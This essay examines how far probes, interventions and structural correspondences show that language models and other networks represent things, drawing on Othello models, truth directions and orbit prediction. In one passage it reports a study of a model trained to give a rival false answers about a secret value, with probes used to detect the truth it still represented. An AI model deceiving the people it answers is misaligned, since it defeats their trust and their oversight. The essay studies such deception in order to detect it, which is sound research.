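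Roughly, each activation identifies the input that produced it. An unrestricted mapping can therefore compute the algorithm's output after any swap and select an activation that makes the network produce the same output.

Their experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. One task was to complete a sentence about two friends, in which one gives something to the other, with the name of the recipient. With a flexible enough mapping, language models with random weights agreed with the proposed algorithm on 100% of swaps. The mapping itself was performing the computation, much as a powerful probe does. Agreement was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in the mapping's training.

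Geiger and colleagues accept that such a network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, since the mapping lets researchers control the network as the algorithm predicts. But they deny that this explains much. If a child can compare pairs of faces by the three steps above, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we expect the child to be able to compare pairs of arrows too. An arbitrary mapping fitted to faces gives us no reason to expect the same of a network.

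That is a good reply, and it suggests that researchers should test mappings on new kinds of input instead of only requiring the mappings to be linear. Linear mappings can mislead too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) used one to make it look as if a subject's gender determines whether a verb is singular or plural, so that "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are", which is not how any competent model of English works.

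A toy version shows how it can happen. Suppose an activation contains two numbers. One is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and later layers ignore it. The other is −1 for singular and 1 for plural, and later layers use it to choose the verb. "The man" gives (−1, −1). Now describe the same activation by two new quantities:

- gender, which is −1
- gender minus number, which is 0

This mapping is linear and reversible. If we swap in the woman's gender value, 1, and keep the difference at 0, number must also become 1. The network then switches to "are", so gender appears to control the verb even though no part of the network uses it.

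Harding's second condition would catch this case, since the output of a probe for number would change after the swap. It might miss other cases, because some directions affect the verb without distinguishing singular subjects from plural ones. *Parasite Features* offers two other checks. In genuine number agreement, activations for singular and plural subjects lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs before any intervention. In the false case, activations for men and women both lay in the singular region, and only the intervention moved any of them out.

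The other check is to remove the directions that the mapping uses. In Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly, a linear mapping seemed to find a signal for carrying the one. Removing the two dimensions that the mapping used lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Other parts of the model might have compensated, but such a small drop makes it doubtful that the model normally used that signal to carry.

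### A test for mediation

Even if a network passes all of these tests, we may still not know which of two correlated properties a signal represents. According to Shea, it represents the property whose correlation with the signal explains success without help from a further correlation. Harding notes that she hasn't discussed what such an "unmediated role" would be in a language model, though she intends her framework to be compatible with it. The test below follows from the two sets of definitions, but it is a proposal, not an established method.

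Researchers would first need sentences in which the grammatical number of a verb's subject differs from that of the noun nearest to the verb. The two are the same in "the skater is happy". *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) uses suitable pairs, such as "The skater that the officer loves is happy" and "The skater that the officers love is happy". With singular and plural versions of both nouns, neither noun's number predicts the other's, so researchers can train a separate probe for each noun's number.

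Researchers might find two signals, one for each property. They could then remove each in turn and see which removal makes the network choose more wrong verbs. The harder case is a single signal that correlates with both properties.

Suppose that in 1,000 sentences like those the network learned from, the two nouns are both singular or both plural in 900 and differ in the other 100. The signal matches both nouns in the 900. In the other 100, it matches the nearest noun 60 times and the subject 40 times, and the verb always follows the signal. The researchers could use Harding's interventions to make the signal match the nearest noun in every sentence and, separately, to make it always match the subject.

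| Intervention | Signal matches nearest noun | Signal matches subject | Correct verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 960 | 940 | 940 |
| Match the nearest noun | 1,000 | 900 | 900 |
| Match the subject | 900 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

This is Shea's test of strengthening a correlation, carried out inside a network. The signal originally matched the nearest noun's number more closely than the subject's, but making that match perfect worsens the network's performance. The nearest noun's number helps explain the network's success only because it is usually the same as the subject's. On Shea's theory, the signal therefore represents the subject's number, and misrepresents it in 60 sentences. Neander might say instead that the signal correctly represents the nearest noun in those 60 sentences, if its function is to respond to that noun, and the interventions would not refute her.

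The researchers would have to count successes over sentences like those in the training data. Sentences whose nouns differ help separate the two properties, but a test set made up mostly of them would misstate how much each correlation contributed during training. The interventions should also keep the signal within its usual range and change it along the direction that normally distinguishes sentences, or they might create another false feature.

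Earlier signals need a different comparison. A network might first register whether the nearest noun is singular or plural, then use other information to decide whether that noun is the subject. In that case, the earlier signal could represent the nearest noun's number, as some cells represented colour in Shea's simplified visual system. Researchers could use swaps to test whether the network combines its earlier signals as the proposed algorithm does.

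The test fails if the two properties, the subject's number and the nearest noun's number, always matched in training. Both interventions would then leave the signal unchanged on every sentence like those the network was trained on. Harding suggests that when researchers can't change the information about one property without changing the information about the other, it may be indeterminate which of them the activations represent. Shea could sometimes still choose between them. If the people who wrote the training texts made their verbs agree with the subject, then the subject's number determined which answers training rewarded, even if the nearest noun's number always matched it. No intervention on the network could reveal this, so researchers would have to study how people produced the text.

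## What have these tests found in trained models?

The best-studied case is a small network trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. If a line of the opponent's discs lies between the new disc and another of the player's own, the discs in that line change colour. A move is legal only if it changes at least one disc.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million randomly generated games. Each game was a list of moves, such as "F5, D6, C3", and the model learned to predict the next move. The training data included neither the rules nor a description of the board. After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

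### Reading the board and changing it

The researchers trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time, only a little better than the rate of about 27% for an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer had an error rate as low as 1.7%.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, raise the possibility that these more powerful probes computed the board themselves from the list of moves. One reason to doubt this is that the probes were wrong about 25% of the time on the activations of an untrained network, even though those activations also preserve some information about the moves.

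Interventions provide better evidence. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe read one square differently, for example as black instead of white. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed as errors. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the adjustment and 0.12 with it. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game can reach, for which the network can't have memorized the right moves. Errors there fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

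The board signal meets Harding's conditions of information and use. It can also be wrong, since training reinforced predicting legal moves, and altering the signal makes the network predict moves that are illegal on the real board. But the experimenters caused these errors. It would be more convincing to take one of the network's own rare illegal moves and show that correcting the signal for one square corrects the move.

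The researchers got the best results only when they changed several layers. When they changed just one, the next layer sometimes restored the original square, because it also drew on activations they hadn't changed. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) suggests that the network builds up the board over several layers and also uses it in several layers. If so, the vehicle isn't the activation of any single layer.

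### Black or white, mine or yours?

Linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white, while the network most simply encodes whether each disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to classify discs as "mine" or "yours". These were up to 99.6% accurate, compared with only about 75% for linear probes for black and white.

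A little arithmetic shows how both results can be true of the same network. Let c be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. Let p be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. Then

o = cp

is 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. A network that encodes o and p also carries all the information about c, because c = op. But recovering c requires multiplying two quantities, which a weighted sum can't do and a probe with a hidden layer can.

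Interventions also support the "mine or yours" reading. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner by adding the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations, which reduced errors from 2.72 to 0.10. For each square, the same direction works whichever player is about to move. A direction that meant "black" would have shifted the activations the wrong way on half the turns.

Shea's theory gives a further reason to prefer "mine or yours". If every disc changed colour and the other player were about to move, the same moves would be legal. To explain why a predicted move is legal, we therefore need to add whose turn it is if we describe the discs by colour, but not if we describe them as the player's or the opponent's. This means the correlation with ownership has an unmediated role in the explanation, while the role of the correlation with colour is mediated.

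Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, checked how much of the probes' success simpler facts could explain. Garg gave a classifier a summary of which player had placed each disc, but not which discs had later changed colour. This baseline was right about black, white or empty 80% of the time. Garg then measured how much of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score each probe closed:

(probe − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

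The linear black-or-white probe closed (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −30% of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy, so it did worse than the baseline. The linear mine-or-yours probe closed 92% of the gap. This is good evidence that the activations track changes in who owns each disc, although the comparison doesn't test whether the network uses this information.

### How much of the board?

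At 99.6% accuracy per square, all 64 squares would be right only about 77% of the time (0.996⁶⁴) if errors on different squares were independent. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found similar results in other networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, they trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

The network doesn't always seem to need the whole board to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of a game, it often computed the correct set of moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Simpler rules may be enough as the board fills up, because most of the empty squares become legal moves. But changing the board signal late in the game still changed the predictions as expected, with an average of 0.112 errors. The network probably has more than one way to find a legal move, and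 the board signal contributes to at least one of them.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Othello models to output the whole board in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* Even when the predicted board was wrong, it often allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. In another test, they randomly assigned each board a 0 or a 1, fine-tuned the models on a few examples, and checked whether two games that had reached the same board got the same answer. The transformer, the type of network Li and colleagues used, gave matching answers about 70% of the time, whether or not it had first trained on Othello.

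Vafa and colleagues conclude that the models recover "enough of" the board to find the legal moves. This limits what the board signal could be used for, but it does not show that the signal is absent. When a network is trained to predict legal moves, distinguishing two boards that allow the same moves does not improve its score. Training can also change which squares affect the network's predictions. Li and colleagues found that a predicted move depended mostly on the squares that made it legal in the network trained on random games, but also on many other squares in one trained on championship games, where players try to win.

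### Four standards for belief

Researchers can compute the layout of a board, but it is harder to know what to look for when they test whether a language model represents a sentence as true. The activations for "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain" differ in many ways, and only some of those differences concern truth. Researchers want to find a truth signal partly because it might show when a model outputs something that it represents as false.

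Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for calling such a signal belief-like:

- **Accuracy**: the signal is mostly right about facts the model should have learned.
- **Coherence**: it treats related sentences consistently. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it marks "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence doesn't change the verdict.
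- **Uniformity**: the same way of reading the signal works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use**: the model's output depends on it.

Signals can meet each standard to different degrees. Herrmann and Levinstein chose the standards partly because signals that meet them are useful to people interpreting the model, a motive that Shea keeps out of his theory. They still would not count a signal as belief-like if it was useful to interpreters but did nothing in the model.

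High accuracy on one set of sentences is not enough to show that a probe detects truth. The two philosophers had earlier tested probes that other researchers had trained to detect true statements. The training data contained sentences such as "Penguins can fly" but not "Penguins cannot fly". When they tested the probes on negated sentences about common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after further training on other negated sentences.

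Adding negations to the data is easy, but a harder problem is that researchers have to train and test probes on settled facts, which are also easy to look up and widely believed. A probe that tracked "believed by most Westerners" instead of truth would pass a test of accuracy on such facts, and those beliefs are coherent enough that it would pass many tests of coherence too. This is the disjunction problem again, because many properties fit the data as well as truth does.

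### Pulling truth apart from its correlates

Wording is one such correlate. Garg trained classifiers on the letters and words of the statements, without a language model, and compared them with published truth probes. On statements about which of two numbers is larger, wording alone predicted truth with an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.99, so a probe's high accuracy on them shows very little. But when Garg trained the wording classifier on these statements and tested it on statements about Spanish vocabulary, it did no better than chance (0.49). The published probes reached 0.97 on the same transfer. They must rely on something that the two kinds of true statement share besides their words, which is good evidence of uniformity.

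Other well-known probes did worse in this comparison. Probes that read a user's age, gender or education from a model's activations scored between 0.94 and 0.98, but a classifier given only the text of the conversation scored between 0.92 and 0.98. The users were invented characters whose lines were meant to reveal these attributes, so the probes' high scores can't show that the model represents these attributes.

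A truth signal might also depend on how familiar a statement looks. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, added typos to statements, negated them, translated them or rearranged their word order. They retrained their probes on each altered set, so a drop in performance couldn't come from training a probe on one kind of sentence and testing it on another. In all ten models, true and false statements became harder to separate as the sentences became less like ordinary text.

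Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is shallow. However, a model may also fail to recognize what a garbled sentence is about, as a person might. For one model, they measured how well its own true-or-false answers separated true statements from false ones, and this separation declined more steeply than that of the probes. So the result counts against coherence, but it does not show that the signal represents familiarity instead of truth.

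Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, separated the truth from the answer a model is supposed to give. The prompt contained a secret value, 0 or 1, which the model had to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival.

| Who asks | Secret value | Answer the task calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

On the ally's trials, the last two columns are identical, so a probe trained only on those trials could have learned to read either one. Jayabahu tested such a probe on the rival's trials by measuring how often it scored a trial with the value 1 above a trial with the value 0. Guessing would give 0.5. In a version of Gemma-2-9B trained with rewards for deceiving rivals, the result was 0.006, meaning the probe ranked almost every pair in reverse.

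A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's result doesn't show that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it. The truth was still there, but the first probe had been detecting something closer to the prescribed answer. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, which may have contributed to the difference. More importantly, the secret value was written in the prompt, so the second probe may have been detecting a copy of the input, and Jayabahu didn't test whether the model used that information.

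*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) examined what a model's training texts treat as true, using falsehoods that people of an earlier era believed. The direction separating these from falsehoods nobody believed was nearly at right angles to the truth direction. So the truth direction does not just measure whether somebody has believed a statement, though according to the paper it may track coherence or likelihood.

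*Social Priors* (2026) fitted a truth direction to the language model Qwen3-32B and applied it unchanged to versions of the model fine-tuned on texts about different "worlds". The direction still separated ordinary true and false statements well. Negating a claim lowered its score if the claim came from the model's own world and raised it if the claim came from another world. This held in all 12 testable cases. So the same claim could look true in one model and false in another, although the facts were the same for both.

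We would expect this if the direction represents truth and training can mislead a model about it, but also if the direction represents what the model's training texts assert. The second reading fits the claim in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) that language models encode a simple notion of truth as consistency with most of the examples in their training data.

Shea's requirement helps to choose between them, but the answer depends on how the model was trained. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people write. A signal that matched common assertions perfectly would help the model predict texts that repeat a popular misconception, while one that matched the truth perfectly would make those predictions worse. So after pretraining alone, truth helps to explain the model's success mainly because people tend to write true things, which makes its role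 mediated. Later training that rewards correct answers could give truth an unmediated role, at least on subjects where the raters knew the answers.

Evidence of use is also incomplete. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* reports that changing a model's activations along the truth direction nudges it towards true completions, but that the model's predictions sometimes disagree with the signal. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that not every model has a consistent truth direction, and that whether a model has one is closely related to how capable it is. According to *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), common linear classifiers don't find reliable directions, partly because they leave out statements that a model has no basis for calling either true or false.

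### Tracing the steps of an answer

In both cases, researchers decided in advance which property to look for. A sparse autoencoder makes this unnecessary. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very long list. Researchers call these directions "features" and work out afterwards what each one responds to. Barez and colleagues report that by mid-2024 the method worked on models with billions of weights.

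*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a feature that Templeton and colleagues (2024) found in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in descriptions, in different languages and in pictures. It responds most strongly only when the bridge is present, so it is not a feature for bridges or famous landmarks in general. When Templeton and colleagues fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model what its physical form was, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

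Beckmann and Queloz take this as evidence that the model actively uses the feature. The experiment shows that the feature can affect the output, but it is weaker evidence about what the feature does in an ordinary conversation, because ten times the normal maximum is far outside the range that later layers usually receive. It would be better evidence if turning the feature off stopped the model from answering questions about the bridge but not about other landmarks.

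Researchers can also follow several features through a calculation, as Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did with Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When the model completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answers "Austin". The researchers found that features for Texas were active while the model computed this answer, even though the prompt doesn't mention Texas. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

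This comes closer to what Shea requires, because the contents fit together into an algorithm that first finds the state and then its capital. A signal that meant only "Dallas" would not explain why the replacement produced the capital of California. The researchers also found a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the two-step calculation is only part of how the model answers.

Lindsey and colleagues reported that the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured a small part of what the model was doing. The published examples are therefore good evidence that such steps occur, but not that they are typical.

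### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A model can also predict very well without the content that researchers expected to find. Vafa and colleagues trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where each planet would go next. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. The simulation used Newton's law, on which the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to

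m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to predict the size of this force, and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. They got a different formula for each sample of solar systems. In one formula, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and didn't depend on distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law. They conclude that the network had learned separate rules of thumb instead of one general law.

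Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for what such a network might have learned instead. They noticed that Vafa and colleagues had represented each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so the network had to learn which symbols stood for neighbouring places, and it learned this poorly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers and added some noise during training, then varied how many past positions the network could use.

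When the model could use 100 past positions, linear probes recovered the shape of the planet's elliptical orbit, accounting for 99.8% of the variation. When it could use only two, the probes accounted for 99.9% of the variation in the force and about 90% in the shape of the ellipse.

The mathematics of orbits suggests why. If x₀ and x₁ are a planet's last two positions and Δt is the time between them, its next position is approximately

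x₂ = 2x₁ − x₀ + aΔt²,

where a is its acceleration towards the sun. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends its path. In the units that Liu and colleagues used, Δt is 0.2 and the acceleration is 1 at a distance of 1, so the planet falls 0.04 towards the sun in each step. A network that sees only two positions has to work out this correction, and so needs something equivalent to the force. A network that sees 100 can fit an ellipse and continue along it.

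The two networks can succeed at the same task with different algorithms, so on Shea's theory their signals can have different contents. It would have been a mistake to infer from the first network's accurate predictions that it represented force, or from the failure to find force that it represented nothing.

Liu and colleagues used only probes and did not change any signal to see whether the predictions changed with it. A high probe score can also be misleading. In the network with 100 positions, the probes still accounted for about 90% of the variation in force. Without a baseline like Garg's, it is hard to tell whether that network computes something close to force or whether force is easy to estimate from an orbit's shape.

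### Representation or a look-up table?

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that representations partly drive the behaviour of language models. He gives four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces the behaviour. He then argues that some important cases can't be explained by describing the models as huge look-up tables that store pieces of text and retrieve them with some randomness, as some critics do. In his view, this leaves representation as the only viable alternative.

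The Othello network supports this step. Li and colleagues trained another copy of the network after removing every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, about a quarter of all games. On the full test data, which included games with that opening, only 0.02% of its top predictions were illegal moves. A table of stored training games would have had no entries for games with that opening.

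Yetman's conditions refer to robust behaviour, whereas Shea's refer to success. Yetman argues that a map of Toronto is still a map when someone systematically misreads it and gets lost as reliably as a careful reader finds the way. Shea could answer that a street map gets its content from the people who made it, so the example doesn't show where an animal's or a network's signals get theirs. Without a standard of success, it is also harder to decide which correlation gives a signal its content. A signal that correlates with both the subject of a sentence and the nearest noun could satisfy Yetman's conditions for representing each. He can accept this because he argues only that language models represent something and remains neutral about what they represent.

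The cases in this section satisfy the stricter set of conditions to different degrees:

| Signal | Information | Use | Possible error | Unmediated role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine or yours, in Othello | Yes | Yes | Yes, on altered boards | Yes, given the rules |
| Truth direction | Yes, for several subjects | Some evidence | Depends on its function | Doubtful after pretraining alone |
| Golden Gate Bridge | Yes | Shown at extreme strength | Plausible, if training gave it a function | Not tested |
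| Texas, on the way to "Austin" | Yes | Yes | Yes, after replacement | Likely |
| Force, from two positions | Yes | Not tested | Not tested | Likely, given the mathematics |

The strongest reply to Yetman is that he leaves out a third possibility. A network could rely on many narrow rules of thumb that cover more cases than a look-up table but don't form a model of anything. Vafa and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 that found such "bags of heuristics", one in a network trained on Othello and the other in a network doing arithmetic. If language models generally work this way, showing that they don't use look-up tables doesn't establish that they use representations.

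How much such rules count against representation depends on what they respond to. An Othello rule might favour a certain square whenever the opponent has a disc next to it. To apply that rule, the network needs a signal for whose disc it is, which it has to work out from the whole list of moves because the disc may have been flipped several times. The rule therefore uses a representation of one square, though not of the whole board. But a rule that responds directly to a particular string of words needs no such signal, and a collection of those rules would be more like the reflexes that let a frog wipe its skin without a brain.

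Beckmann and Queloz expect both kinds of mechanism to exist in the same model. That would be enough for Yetman's claim, which is only that representations drive some of the behaviour. But a finding about one answer would not automatically extend to another. The model that used Texas as an intermediate step to answer "Austin" may have answered a similar question about another city from a memorized phrase, and researchers would have to trace that answer separately to find out.

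## Can a model trained only on text represent the world beyond text?

When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin", its features for Texas helped produce the answer. Those features correlate with a place, but also with the word "Texas" and the words that often appear near it. If a model receives only text, produces only text and learned only by predicting text, the correlations between its signals and words might be enough to explain its success.

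The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made this worry famous in 2020 with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at spotting patterns and remembers which signals tend to occur together. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. Its answers are plausible, but it has never encountered a coconut and cannot connect the signals for "coconut" with the fruit. Bender and Koller conclude that the octopus doesn't understand the messages, and that a model trained only on text doesn't either. Williams (2025) takes this thought experiment as his main challenge in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* He points out that although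 Bender and Koller's argument was about understanding language, it raises the same difficulty for internal representations.

Suppose the octopus has an internal signal that is active during messages about coconuts. The octopus succeeds when its replies resemble B's, and the signal's correlation with the word "coconut" directly explains that success. The signal may also correlate weakly with actual coconuts, but this correlation explains the success only if we add that the islanders' messages depend on what is on the islands. On Shea's theory, the correlation with actual coconuts therefore has a mediated role in the explanation.

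The octopus lacks a kind of success that depends on coconuts. The length of the cable isn't the problem, since Shea's robot has a register that responds to the robot's position only through a sensor, and the register still represents position. Suppose somebody threw the octopus a fish whenever its advice led A to a coconut. The cable and the messages could stay the same, but a signal that matched where the coconuts were would now directly explain why the octopus got fed.

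### Maps in the head

Some defenders of language models answer the octopus argument with a relation other than correlation. A structural correspondence is a mapping under which relations among internal states match relations among things outside. On a road map, Cardiff might be 6.5 cm to the right of Swansea because the city is 65 km to the east. More exactly, let f assign each vehicle to something in the world. A relation V among the vehicles corresponds to a relation H in the world if, for every pair of vehicles,

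V(vᵢ, vⱼ) holds exactly when H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ)) holds.

The two relations needn't be of the same kind. On a weather map, for example, differences in colour match differences in temperature.

Shea's main example is the rat's place cells. These cells form a map through how they activate one another, not through their arrangement in the hippocampus, where cells for neighbouring locations are not next to each other. Cells for nearby locations tend to activate each other, probably because they fire in sequence as the rat explores. When the rat is resting, the cells also fire in sequences that match routes it has taken or is about to take. Current evidence suggests that the rat uses these sequences to plan, in effect running through several routes to the food and following the shortest.

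Suppose one sequence of cells reaches the food's location in three steps and another takes five. Choosing the shorter sequence gets the rat to the food sooner because cells that activate each other stand for places that are close together. If someone scrambled the connections between the cells, each cell could still fire at its own location as reliably as before, but the shortest sequence would no longer correspond to the shortest route. Planning therefore depends on the connections between cells matching the distances between places, and each cell's correlation with its own location doesn't provide that match.

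Structural correspondences are even easier to find than correlations. Suppose four neurons are paired arbitrarily with four macaques that differ in rank, and one neuron "outranks" another whenever its macaque outranks the other's. This relation among the neurons matches the macaques' hierarchy perfectly. It counts as a relation because, in the loosest sense, a relation is just a list of ordered pairs. Four neurons form 16 ordered pairs, so there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, such relations among them, and for any hierarchy and any pairing, one of these will match. Shea remarks that, in the same way, the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London already corresponded to the towns and rivers of India before the Survey of India drew its maps.

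He therefore requires that the system exploit the correspondence. Later processing must be systematically sensitive to the relation among the vehicles. The rat's brain, for example, is sensitive to which cells activate each other but not to their colour. The relation in the world must also matter to the system's task functions, and the correspondence must explain success without relying on a further correspondence. The octopus example bears on this last condition, because a model's internal states may match the structure of the world only by matching the statistics of text, which in turn match the world.

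### Colours, places and dates

Researchers have found many such matches. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues took the list of numbers that a language model used for "king", subtracted the one for "man" and added the one for "woman". The result was roughly the list for "queen".

Abdou and colleagues (2021), whose study Williams describes, recorded the activations of the language models BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA for prompts that mentioned colours such as violet, turquoise and olive. They compared these activations with the colours' positions in CIELAB, a three-coordinate system in which colours that look more different to people are further apart. One way to make this comparison is to check whether the distances between pairs of colours in the two spaces agree. If violet is further from olive than from turquoise in CIELAB, for example, the activation for "violet" should also be further from the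 one for "olive" than from the one for "turquoise". The researchers found a modest but statistically significant match with both of the methods they used, although the models had learned about colour from text alone.

Gurnee and Tegmark gave Llama 2 and Pythia models prompts that named a place or a dated event. They trained linear probes on the models' activations, and the probes could predict where the place was or when the event happened. Along certain directions, the activations for events were ordered by date, and those for places were ordered in a similar way.

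These matches are too systematic to be accidents like the pebbles, but Williams points out that they could still be side effects. "Turquoise" and "navy" each tend to appear alongside particular words, and a model that captured only these patterns of use would end up with similar activations for words that name similar colours. A probe would then find the structure of colour space even if the model's success depended only on the structure of the text.

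The ordered activations may also not count as a map, because the model may not use the relations between them. A honeybee's dance indicates the direction of nectar, and different dances systematically match different directions. But the watching bees act on one dance at a time and don't compare dances, so Shea denies that they exploit a structural correspondence and attributes the dance's content to correlation. Likewise, a model might use its activation for Tokyo to answer "Japan" without comparing it with the activation for any other city. It would be using a map in Shea's sense if, for example, it compared the distances between the cities' activations to work out whether Seoul or Sydney is closer to Tokyo.

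### Does the model use the match?

Williams divides Shea's requirement into two questions about any proposed correspondence. The first, causal sensitivity, is whether the relation among the internal states affects later processing. The second, success relevance, is whether the system does better at its tasks when that relation more closely matches the one outside the system.

His evidence on causal sensitivity comes from Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), who gave language models prompts such as a question about the capital of Poland, preceded by an example about France. At certain layers, the network added a particular vector, or list of numbers, to the activation, which changed the model's answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". The researchers then added the same vector during other prompts, and it pushed the model from "China" towards "Beijing" and from "Somalia" towards "Mogadishu". Often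 this only moved the right city up the model's ranking of possible answers, and in 37% of cases it had no effect.

A small example shows why this could count as using a relation. If France's activation is (2, 1) and Paris's is (2, 4), the offset between them is (0, 3). Adding this offset to Poland's activation of (5, 1) gives (5, 4), which could be the activation for Warsaw. Williams suggests that the models may compute such offsets from the example in the prompt, but admits that this goes beyond the data. The experiment shows that adding one fixed vector often turns a country into its capital, but not that the network got this vector by comparing France with Paris.

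Sensitivity to an internal relation does not alone establish what that relation corresponds to. A frog's brain might be sensitive to the distances among its own activity patterns, and those distances might by chance match the distances among asteroids in a remote galaxy. But the asteroids would not help to explain how the frog catches prey. We need to know what counts as success for a language model before we can decide whether capitals help to explain it.

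### Warsaw or Kraków?

Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anybody hears about it for a while. A model that still answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital, but succeeds if its task is to predict what people would write next.

He identifies a model's task from its training history, as Shea identifies an animal's task from its learning. On this view, a model with only pretraining has a task within language, but fine-tuning on human ratings can give it a task that extends beyond text.

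A model trained only to continue text could still represent the world beyond text. For example, to continue a text by someone who is bad at geography, a model might start from the real capital and then adjust its answer away from the truth. Williams proposes an experiment to test whether a model works this way. Researchers would change the arrangement of its activations to match the real relation between countries and capitals more closely, then do the same for the statistical relation between their names, and see which change improved performance more. The two relations must differ somewhere for the test to work, and they probably do, since Australia is likely mentioned with Sydney more often than with Canberra.

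The result could depend heavily on which statistics the researchers chose. In a hypothetical set of 100 countries, the capital is the city most often mentioned with the country in 88 cases. In another 10, such as Australia, a different city is mentioned more often, but people who write "the capital of Australia is" still usually name the real capital next. In the last 2, the capital has just moved, and the old capital is still the city people mention most and the one they name as the capital.

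| What the model's activations match | Gives the most probable next word | Gives the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| City mentioned most with the country | 90 | 88 |
| Real capital | 98 | 100 |
| City people name as the capital | 100 | 98 |

If we judge the model by truth, the real capital does best. If we judge it by prediction, the real capital does better than the crude statistic, by 98 to 90, but worse than the more refined statistic in the bottom row. Researchers who tested only the crude statistic could therefore wrongly conclude that a pretrained model's success depended on geography, when it depended on reports about geography.

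The model that imitates a poor geographer is harder to judge. It might combine one signal for the capital with another for how much the writer knows, just as the capital and the writer's knowledge jointly affect what the writer says. The same kind of match between internal and external steps is why colour could be a content in Shea's simplified visual system. But the first signal could instead represent "the city that well-informed people name". That content would fit the same steps, and it would predict text better whenever well-informed people were out of date.

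Chen and colleagues (2023) ran part of the experiment on two pretrained models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They trained probes to read a city's latitude and longitude from the activations, then pushed the activations towards or away from the values the probes associated with the city's true position. Pushing them away made the models much worse at naming a city's country, while pushing them closer helped only a little, perhaps because the models were already near their best.

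Williams has two reservations about this result. The researchers scored the answers by whether they were true, though for models that have only been pretrained, the right measure is how probable the answers were as text. They also didn't test any rival structure, such as which place names occur together. The researchers also moved the activation for one city at a time, so the experiment is better evidence that the models use information about a city's position than that they use relations between cities.

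### Reference at second hand

Coelho Mollo and Millière are more confident that some language models represent the world. They first circulated their paper in 2023 and published the final version in February 2026. They argue that a network's activations must meet two conditions to refer to something outside text without a human interpreter supplying the meaning. The activations must carry information about the thing, and they must have a history of selection that gave them the function of carrying that information. In their view, models can meet both without cameras or bodies.

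Models trained only on text get their information from the people who wrote the texts. What people see and do influences what they write, so their texts carry some information about the world, and a model trained on them picks it up. Most people learn about quarks and ancient cities in a similarly indirect way, from books and diagrams. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that the difference is still substantial, since models depend on people's reports for everything.

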